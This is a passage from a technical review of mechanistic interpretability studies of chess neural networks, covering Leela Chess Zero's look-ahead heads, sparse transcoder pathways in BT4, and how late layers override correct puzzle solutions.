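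Jenner and colleagues write that smolgen would likely make it much harder to understand how the network computes its attention patterns. They avoided the problem by working with the final patterns, which already include smolgen's contribution. This is valid for the ablations, because setting an entry to zero removes the connection regardless of what produced it. However, the experiments therefore do not show how L12H12 comes to connect the right two squares.

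Smolgen does not make weight reading impossible. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, use a module that follows the same steps, and describe its last matrix as mixing a set of fixed templates. In these terms, a head's extra scores are:

s(i, j) = m₁T₁(i, j) + m₂T₂(i, j) + …

Each template T is part of the weights and assigns a number to every pair of squares, so a researcher could draw the templates without running the network and look for knight moves or diagonals. The amounts m depend on the position, so the weights alone do not show which mixture L12H12 receives in a given puzzle.

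The mixtures may be fairly stable. In one of their own networks, Monroe and colleagues compared the extra scores for the same head and query square across positions and found an average correlation of 0.770, compared with 0.230 for the query-key part. This suggests that much of the board's geometry stays the same from one position to the next. But they also show a head in another network whose extra scores cover many kinds of movement early in a game and mainly king moves near the end, so a label that fits one phase of play may not fit another. Nobody has reported the same measurements for the network that Jenner and colleagues studied.

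### No algorithm and no test of search

The first limitation Jenner and colleagues list is that they did not identify the precise algorithm the network uses. The network might start from a promising checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or it might consider several first moves and judge each by what could follow. Jenner told Filan that the experiments do not distinguish between the two. The team had hoped to find a clear search tree, but settled for a broader definition of look-ahead because it fit what they could show.

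Jenner's team also did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which they regard as search. A network could represent one promising line, find a flaw in it, and fall back on a safe move without examining any other line. In a few hand-picked puzzles with two winning first moves, they found that the network still predicted a win when they disrupted one of the moves, but not when they disrupted both. One would expect this if the network tracked both moves, but they never tested it systematically and left the trial out of the paper. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later investigated both alternative moves and longer lines.

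The experiments provide even less evidence about the network's objective. In the discussion of the blog post, Jenner said the experiments could not show whether the network is "trying" to win or pursuing some other objective that usually coincides with winning. Jenner thought the network probably doesn't contain a separate representation of its objective that someone could replace with another, and noted that it could search using many chess-specific rules without representing the aim of winning anywhere.

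## Leela Chess Zero: longer lines, alternative moves and sparse components

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play up to its third move. Cruz used the same network and the same three methods to study later moves in that line and to look for an alternative line. Each player's turn again counts as one move, so the solver makes the first, third, fifth and seventh. Cruz concludes that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead, which includes three of the solver's own moves after the current one.

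### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz reused the earlier set of about 22,000 filtered puzzles for lines of three and five moves, and collected about 2,200 more with lines of exactly seven moves. Cruz then grouped the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves go to the same square and the third goes to a different one, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ. Cruz analyzed only groups with at least 50 puzzles.

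Patching the fifth move's target square lowered the odds of the correct first move in most groups of five-move puzzles. For the seventh move, the effect was small in most groups, and Cruz places that move near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probe accuracy also fell for more distant moves, and for the seventh move the probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on one with random weights. The exception was the opponent's fourth move, which was harder to predict than the solver's fifth. Probes could find the opponent's moves, but patching those moves' target squares had no clear effect unless the solver also used the square.

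The weak result for the seventh move may partly be due to how the puzzles were selected. To get enough of them, Cruz accepted puzzles in which the small comparison network gave the first move a probability of up to 20%, and set no condition on the opponent's reply. Leela's network had to find the first three moves, but not the fifth or seventh. In some of these puzzles, it may not have computed the end of the line, or may not have needed to.

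The type of position matters as much as the distance. Cruz describes three consecutive moves (solver, opponent, solver) by letters for their target squares:

| Pattern | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver then plays elsewhere | Strong |
| ABC | The moves go to three different squares | Moderate |
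| ACC | The solver captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

This order holds for the third and fifth moves. In 11223 puzzles, which end in the pattern AAC, patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect, while in 11233 puzzles, which end in ACC, it has hardly any. For the seventh move, the effect is about equal for AAC and ABC.

### The same heads at different distances

The head L12H12 carries information from the third move's target square to the first's. In some five-move puzzles it also carries information from the fifth move's target square to the first's, and in a few groups of seven-move puzzles it does so weakly from the seventh's. Cruz proposes that the head responds to the pattern AAC wherever it occurs in the line, and that when the pattern occurs twice, the later occurrence usually takes precedence.

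This would be a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance, but it doesn't fit every case. In 12334 puzzles, the head should mainly carry information from the square of the fifth move, but it mainly carries information from the square of the third. In two groups of seven-move puzzles, the head seems to connect squares that Cruz could not identify.

The head's importance also varies by type of puzzle. Patching its output in three-move 112 puzzles lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. No other head had as large an effect in any of the three-move groups. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no head had a strong effect, so the information there may be carried by many components. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. L12H17 matters mostly in five-move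 puzzles, where it carries information from the third move's square to the first's.

### Two lines at once

To test whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz needed positions with two good lines. The network had to assign a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves and at least 70% to every later move in both lines. The first and third moves of the two lines had to use four different squares, and neither line could be a quick checkmate. Of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. Cruz reports patching results for four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

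Patching the target square of either line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move. L12H12 mostly carried information from the third square of each line to the first square of the same line. In a few handmade positions with two ways to force checkmate, however, it also connected the third square of one line to the first square of the other.

Cruz takes the patching result as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result does suggest that B's later move affects how the network scores B's first move. But B's lower score is enough to explain the rise in A's probability, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Suppose A and B have equal scores and every other move is negligible. If patching lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 73% without any change in how the network computes A's score.

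The network appears to prepare follow-ups for two candidate moves in one pass, and its output layer then ranks those two moves. That would count as search under a loose definition, where search means comparing several lines. But nobody has shown that the network evaluates the position at the end of each line, considers different replies by the opponent, or tries a new line when the first one fails. Cruz also acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

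The reader who had objected that Leela might only recognize patterns spanning several moves tested the network's behavior on 1,895 composed chess problems with exactly one winning move, including 1,274 checkmates in fewer than ten moves. If the network finds the correct move by finding the checkmate, its estimated chance of winning should rise sharply. The estimate was only about 40% on the checkmates it solved, compared with about 30% on those it missed. Longer checkmates were no harder for it than shorter ones.

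One of the look-ahead researchers replied that the problems were probably so hard that the network often chose the right first move because it looked natural. The original study had used the small network to exclude such cases. The reply is a fair objection to treating the test as evidence against look-ahead in the filtered puzzles. But the researcher also conceded by this argument that the network finds many correct moves without seeing why they work, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns.

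### Replacing whole modules with sparse components

Squares and heads are coarse units, because each can carry many kinds of information at once. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a later Leela network, BT4, into much smaller parts. BT4 also has 15 layers but is wider, with 1,024 activations per square and 32 heads per layer. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) identifies BT4 as a version of the Chessformer architecture and notes that the earlier look-ahead results came from a different, smaller network.

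Each BT4 layer has an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a substitute for each. The substitute for an MLP is called a transcoder:

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E), output ≈ W_D z + b_D

Here x is the MLP's input at one square. The first step computes an activation for each of 16,384 components, and TopK sets all but the 30 largest to zero. Each remaining component then adds a fixed direction, its column of W_D, to the output.

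The substitute for attention also has 16,384 components per layer, with 30 active at each square. Each works like a tiny attention head that moves a single number:

zᵢ = attention(i, 1) × (v · x₁) + … + attention(i, 64) × (v · x₆₄)

The list v determines what the component reads from each square, and the component writes zᵢ times another fixed list at square i. Because so few components are active, a researcher may be able to name each one.

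To fit the components, the team ran BT4 on positions from Lichess games and adjusted the substitutes until their outputs resembled those of the original modules. They used 800 million sampled tokens, each representing one square, which is the equivalent of 12.5 million full boards. The substitutes explain more than 60% of the variance in every module's output and perform worst on attention in the middle layers. They therefore miss a sizable part of the computation in some layers.

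### Checking the names against the rules of chess

Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where a component was most active, guessed what it represented, and wrote a rule that a program could check. For a component named "opponent's knight", the program checked whether the active squares held an enemy knight. All of them did (100% precision), and the component was active on every enemy knight (100% recall).

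Tactical components are harder to label accurately. One that supposedly marks where the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate had 67% precision and 10% recall. The team attributes the low recall partly to several components sharing one concept, which is plausible, but the label is still only a rough guide. Three chess players also rated consistency on a scale of 1 to 5. Transcoder components averaged 4.15 and attention components 3.73, while the MLP's original neurons averaged 2.05.

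To link components into a pathway, the team removed them one at a time from the running network. If a component has activation a and writes the direction w, the edited activations are:

h′ = h + α × a × w

Setting α = −1 removes exactly what the component contributes. The team measured how each removal changed the probability of a chosen move and kept the components with the largest effects, 200 in their main example. They drew a link wherever removing one component changed a later one's activation by more than 10%. The rest of BT4 ran as usual, so these are activation interventions on the real network. Each pathway is specific to one move in one position.

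### A checkmate at 28.8%

In the main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. A black knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. BT4 gives a probability of 35.8% to capturing the knight with a pawn, 28.8% to the checkmate and 26.1% to capturing on d7 with the queen. Such failures are rare, as BT4 found the right move in 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

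The team first traced the bishop's protection of h7. Three attention components, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the checkmate's probability from 28.75% to 23.35%. Steering against them with α = −2 lowered it to 0.7%. Because steering reverses the components' contribution instead of only removing it, the smaller drop from cutting the connection is a better measure of how much the move depends on them.

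The researchers next examined how the network represents the black rook's defense. A component that marks squares the rook covers along its row was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn, reduced the checkmate's probability to 9.32% and switched off several later components for queen attacks. This result is the more convincing one because the researchers changed one specific fact and the move became less likely, as it should.

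The explanation of why BT4 didn't give the checkmate a higher probability is weaker. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the move's probability to 91.7%. Removing only the component that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes the network overvalue defense, partly by making the queen on h3 seem protected. But when they steered against the component for exchanging queens, which tends to be more active when the queen has protection, the checkmate's probability rose by only 3.62 percentage points. Most of the pawn's effect therefore remains unexplained.

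### Pathways for competing moves

One of the shorter examples uses the same combination as Jenner and colleagues' puzzle, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4. Components for rook attacks are active at h4 before either side has moved, and an attention component in the last layer carries information from h4 to g6. BT4 therefore seems to have a similar look-ahead step, although it is a different network. The pathway also includes the black pawn's defense of g6, so it explains more of the reason for the move than identifying a single important square does.

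Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential components for each of the top two moves in a position. The overlap, measured as shared components divided by all components in either list, averaged 7.05%, or about 13 of the 100. It fell to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move, and was 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

They describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. It fits Cruz's finding of two lines represented side by side, but it adds little evidence of search. BT4 computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends, so different moves would draw on largely different information even if the network never looked ahead. To show search, the team would have to find where in the network the outcomes of two lines are combined and affect the choice of move.

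### Readable weights that depend on the data

A sparse component's weights are easier to read than BT4's own. For example, Lin and colleagues compared the directions that the three bishop components write, after accounting for the network's normalization, and found cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. This supports the claim that the three components perform the same function in different layers.

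However, the compared weights belong to the substitutes, and the team fitted them to reproduce recorded activations. Suppose part of BT4 computes 3a + b, and a and b are equal in every training position. A substitute that computes 4a fits the data perfectly, but in a new position with a = 1 and b = 0, BT4 gives 3 and the substitute gives 4. Someone reading the substitute's weights would also wrongly conclude that b has no effect. Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but requiring that few components be active favors merging features that usually occur together.

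The attention components are more closely tied to BT4 because the team initialized them from its query and key matrices and its smolgen weights. Training then changed them to match the recorded outputs, so their final values still depend on the sampled games.

### Attention maps and features in Chessformer

Monroe and colleagues call smolgen's contribution to attention a geometric bias and compare it with the part computed from queries and keys. In one of their examples, the query square is c1, which holds a white rook. The query-key part highlights important pieces all over the board, while the bias highlights squares a rook's move away. Their sum picks out a pinned black knight on c5.

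The team measured this split in Maia-3, a Chessformer trained to predict human moves, using 30,000 positions. Within a single position, the bias maps for different query squares were almost uncorrelated (0.005), whereas the query-key maps were very similar (0.816). The bias therefore mostly encodes how each square relates to the others, while the query-key part mostly encodes which squares matter in the position. These figures are averages over recorded maps from Maia-3, not Leela.

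The team also trained transcoders on two of Maia-3's middle layers. They could describe 18 of the first 20 features in the earlier layer. The order of features is arbitrary, so this is a fairer sample than a handpicked one. One feature marks squares where a knight could give check, and another marks an enemy knight attacked by a bishop and defended by an enemy bishop. The team based these descriptions on the positions where each feature was most active, and they report no interventions on the features. They call their interpretability results preliminary.

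Smolgen mixes fixed maps called bias templates, and only these could be read without giving the network a position. The paper shows the mixed maps instead of the templates, and a single template need not resemble any piece's moves, because each head adds many together. Even a template that matched a piece's moves perfectly would show only that the network has learned how pieces move, not that it uses this geometry for a move two turns later.

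### Looking for look-ahead in Leela's own weights

No published study appears to have derived a look-ahead step from Leela's weights. Cruz used patching, attention ablations and probes, and Lin and colleagues found their look-ahead pathway by steering in one position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the look-ahead tests on the network that Jenner and colleagues studied and includes the extra heads that Cruz found. It also uses activations and interventions.

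The newest work on a related network, Litman's *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), also relies on ablation. It studied a version of Maia-3 that takes a player's rating as an input. With the weights fixed, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average layer at which ablating heads affected knight forks 0.88 layers deeper. The shift was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one, so it doesn't seem to depend on how many moves the solution takes. Because changing one input changed how much the network depended on each head, the weights alone may not reveal which heads matter.

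The sparse components suggest how a partial derivation might begin. Suppose that component a represents a rook attack at h4 and writes the direction d, and that a later attention component b picks up information using the list v. Ignoring normalization and the layers between them, a's contribution to b at g6 is:

attention(g6, h4) × activation of a at h4 × (v · d)

The last factor consists only of weights. If it is large, b passes on the rook signal whenever it attends to a square where a is active. The other two factors depend on the position, and the name "rook attack" comes from examples. A researcher could replace v with the value matrix of one of BT4's own heads to test whether Leela's weights also read the direction d. That direction would still come from a fit to activations, much as the cheese direction in the bilinear maze agent came from a probe.

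## Leela Chess Zero: correct solutions overridden in the last layers

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only in puzzles that the network solves, so they could not show whether it sometimes looks ahead correctly and still plays a different move. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) compared the moves that the same network would choose after each of its layers. The correct move often ranks first after a middle layer but not after the last one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, their expanded version of the paper (last revised in 2026), calls these cases "forgotten puzzles" and argues that a preference for safe play in the last layers overrides solutions the network has already found.

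### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's policy head computes move probabilities from the final activations. Sandmann and colleagues give it activations from earlier layers instead. This technique, called the logit lens, comes from work on language models. Barez and colleagues describe it as showing what a model would predict if its computation stopped at a given layer.

Leela needs an adapted version. The network rescales its activations after each layer's attention step and again after its feed-forward step (the MLP):

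a = Norm(2.34 × h + attention(h))

next h = Norm(2.34 × a + feedforward(a))

Layer normalization standardizes a square's 768 activations, then applies a learned scale and bias to each. The policy head was trained on activations that had been through all of this rescaling. To read out a chosen layer, Sandmann and colleagues therefore keep the rescaling after it, apart from the biases, and ablate the rest by setting the output of every later attention and feed-forward step to zero. The readout has no trained weights of its own.

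The layers are numbered 0 to 14. In a tournament between the readouts, the one taken before layer 0 had an Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) of 351. Ratings rose to 1,117 for the readout after layer 11 and 1,670 for the one after layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268.

### A checkmate that disappears

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The network ranks retreating the queen to c8 higher, but that move loses.

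| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

Before the move, the network's value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning. When shown the position after the capture on f1, it gives Black a 99.8% chance.

In the early columns, the correct move may lead only because the readout favors captures. After layer 0, four different queen captures share 98% of the probability. The jump to 88.3% at layer 12 looks more like a solution, because that layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first move.

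### The look-ahead evidence on forgotten puzzles

To collect more cases, Sandmann and colleagues filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They required a best line of at least three moves and excluded immediate checkmates. The small comparison network that Jenner and colleagues used had to give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. Leela's network had to rank the correct first move highest after some earlier layer but not at the output, and it had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% in those positions. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. A similar selection of puzzles that Leela's network gets right produced 23,601 for comparison.

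These conditions don't guarantee that the network ever worked out the solution. The correct move has many chances to lead at an earlier layer, and in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles it is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The researchers therefore repeated the three look-ahead experiments:

- **Patching.** The target squares of the first and third moves again had unusually large effects. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 95% of the same patches on random squares did.
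- **Attention.** Setting the single entry in L12H12 to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6%, it had more effect than removing the head's other 4,095 entries together. Two of the four additional heads that Cruz had identified showed a similar pattern.
- **Probes.** Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

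The results closely resemble those on solved puzzles, which is good evidence that the same mechanism is active. To test whether this mechanism produces the intermediate answer, Sandmann and colleagues removed its connections and read the move after layer 13. The correct move normally ranks first at that layer in 3,781 forgotten puzzles. Cutting the look-ahead entries in L12H12 and a second head, L13H3, displaced the correct move from first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when the researchers cut each head's most-attended other entry.

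This links the answer to look-ahead in roughly 1,200 of the 8,648 puzzles. The true number may be much higher, since information can travel by other paths. But the experiments don't show that look-ahead had solved most forgotten puzzles before the network went wrong.

Look-ahead still affects the output in these puzzles. In the checkmate example, cutting the entry in L12H12 lowers the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The mechanism still pushes toward the correct move, but other parts of the network outweigh it.

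### Where the right move is lost

The correct move ranks first in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles after layer 13, and in 63.4% after the attention step of layer 14. The share is zero at the output, after one last feed-forward step, because the researchers selected puzzles that the network gets wrong. Removing that step is enough to make the correct move rank first again in nearly two thirds of the puzzles.

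Similar failures in language models show why this intervention matters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) found that models often represent how many times a letter occurs in a word, but that components in the last two layers, mainly MLPs, suppress the correct count. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), removing an MLP involved in a counting error changed the wrong answer but did not restore the right one. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the researchers suspected that late MLPs were suppressing an answer, but their patching experiment refuted this.

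Even on these unusual puzzles, the last layer fixes more answers than it ruins. The readout after layer 13 gives the right move in only 76.7% of the solved set, so the last layer corrects the remaining puzzles, about 5,500. It replaces a right move with a wrong one in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles. Any account of the override has to explain why the same computation usually helps.

Training on the forgotten puzzles would have taught Leela to prefer the correct moves rather than reject them. Leela's policy learns to match the share of visits that a search gives each move. Sandmann and colleagues reran that search on the puzzles with the original training settings. On average, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. The readout after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was in 77.5% of cases.

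The search succeeds because it evaluates the position after the correct move. The value head gives the solver an average winning chance of 75.6% in that position, compared with 21.6% in the puzzle position. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the one after the network's own choice. The full engine plays the correct move in 53.7% of these puzzles when limited to eight positions, and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048.

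The value head's low estimate in the puzzle position complicates the claim that the network "knows" the answer. The value head uses the same final activations as the policy head, so the last layer may have removed information that both heads needed. Applying the value head after layer 12 would help show whether the network had represented the position as winning or only favored the winning move.

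Behavioral tests revealed that the network plays the wrong move, and they could also show that it recognizes the win one move later. They could not show whether the network never considered the right move or considered it and then chose another, and they could not locate the change in the last layer. A researcher who knew only the look-ahead mechanism would have wrongly expected the network to play the right move, because the mechanism was correctly identified and active but did not determine what the network played.

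### A shift toward safe play

To explain the override, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of moves each layer prefers. They used the handwritten evaluation rules of Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016, which score features such as king safety and threats. For each legal move m, they calculated how much the move changes a score c, then averaged the changes using the layer's move probabilities:

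preference for c = p(m₁) × Δc(m₁) + p(m₂) × Δc(m₂) + …

If a layer gives 75% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that worsens it by 40, its preference for king safety is 15 − 10 = 5.

In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers gave more weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This fits the forgotten puzzles, where the network replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. However, the pattern across layers is only a correlation, and it comes from ordinary positions rather than the puzzles.

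The researchers then tested the explanation with an activation intervention. For each concept, they calculated which change in a layer's activations would most increase the final preference for it, averaged over the game positions and all 64 squares. This gave one direction v, which they added to every square:

h′ = h + α × (average length of h) × v

The best setting was α = −0.5 at layer 13, using the direction for reducing the opponent's threats. The negative sign makes the network less responsive to those threats. Sandmann and colleagues chose this setting on 10,000 general puzzles, where it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. It also recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the forgotten set, excluding 53 that were also in the general set.

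This is a strong result because neither the steering direction nor its strength came from the forgotten set. On the general puzzles, steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles there, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, which implies that about 240 of the 519 gains were not restored solutions. The edit apparently makes the network more willing to play forcing moves in general, which helps because forcing moves often solve puzzles.

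Steering at layer 2 provides better evidence for an override. Pushing the network toward exposing the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles but hardly changed the readouts from the middle layers. About three quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds appeared in the last layer, so the edit worked mostly by weakening that layer's suppression of the move.

### Random directions and stand-in concepts

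As a control, Sandmann and colleagues tried 50 random directions, choosing the best strength for each in the same way. The safety-related directions did much better, which rules out that any disturbance of that size would make the network solve more puzzles.

The comparison with a random direction doesn't show that safety is what matters. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space may have little to do with anything the network uses, whereas the researchers calculated the concept directions specifically to change its choice of move. *SteerCheck* (2026) notes that such random directions match the tested direction only in size, and compares steering vectors with stricter controls. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) likewise builds its baselines from the statistics of real activations. One stricter control for Leela would flip the sign of each position's contribution at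 random before averaging. This would keep the method of calculation but remove most of the consistent link to the concept.

The other Stockfish concepts are a more informative comparison, because the researchers calculated their directions the same way. Many of them also beat the random baseline, though by less. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a concept might work only by marking captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves. Concepts that better separated these move types tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety-related concepts still did better than this relationship predicted. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, was only slightly above the prediction and helped only in the last layers.

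The researchers also chose to group the four as "safety". Stockfish's rules look only one move ahead, and nobody has shown that Leela's network represents safety in a similar form. A reluctance to give up pieces, or a preference for quiet moves, would produce much of the same evidence. The experiments give stronger evidence for a bias in the late layers against risky, forcing moves than for any account of what that bias represents. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the bias. They found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but traced the causes in only one network.

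### Whether the readout can be trusted

The logit lens assumes that the output head can use activations from partway through a network, but this assumption often fails in language models. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers read this way mostly produce uncommon words, probably because the lens can't decode those layers and most of the vocabulary is uncommon. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding accuracy in the middle layers was 5–8%, but rose to 30–36% with a learned translation for each layer.

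A learned translation would be a poor choice for forgotten puzzles because it is trained to agree with the final output, so it could hide the disagreement that defines them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this problem in language models, where a learned translation tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer. It also describes the Jacobian lens, a newer method that translates activations according to their estimated effect on the output. Trying this method on Leela would be a useful independent check.

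The steady rise in playing strength shows that Leela's readouts contain information about good moves. Keeping the biases also makes little difference, changing the solve rate by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. But in the early layers, the ranking of moves is typically negatively correlated with the final ranking. These layers may actually favor different moves, or the policy head may decode their activations incorrectly.

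This doubt therefore applies mainly to puzzles in which the right move ranked first only in early layers. It hardly affects the finding about the last feed-forward step, because the readout just before that step omits only the step itself and the final biases. The remaining concern, common to ablations, is that the policy head may respond oddly to activations it never received in training.

### Could the weights have predicted the override?

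The last feed-forward step has 1,024 neurons and about 1.6 million weights, more than the whole Sokoban network. Leaving out biases, it computes:

zₙ = max(0, wₙ · a)²

output = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₀₂₄d₁₀₂₄

The list wₙ determines what activates a neuron, and dₙ is what the neuron adds to the square's activations. In language models, researchers can multiply dₙ by the output matrix to see which words a neuron makes more or less likely. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) used this method to find neurons that suppress particular groups of words, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that such neurons tend to sit in the last layers. A researcher reading Leela's weights could reasonably have looked for similar neurons.

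Leela's policy head makes this much harder. It passes each square through another nonlinear layer, then scores a move by multiplying values from the square the piece leaves with values from the square where it lands. Suppose a neuron raises one value at the landing square by 1. If the matching value at the starting square is 2, the move's score rises by 2, and if it is −2, the score falls by 2. The neuron's weights are the same in both cases, so the weights alone don't show whether it promotes or suppresses a move. Lin and colleagues trained sparse substitutes for a later Leela network that might make the neurons' roles easier to name, but the substitutes depend on recorded activations.

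Even a clear list of suppressing neurons would not have been enough to predict that Leela would reject the winning capture on f1. *Universal Neurons* used activations to show that suppression neurons are far more active when the next word really is one of those they suppress, which the output weights alone would not reveal. For Leela, a careful reading of the weights might have shown that the last step can lower the score of a risky capture. But a researcher would also need to know how strongly the earlier layers supported the capture on f1 and how active the suppressing neurons were, and both depend on the position.
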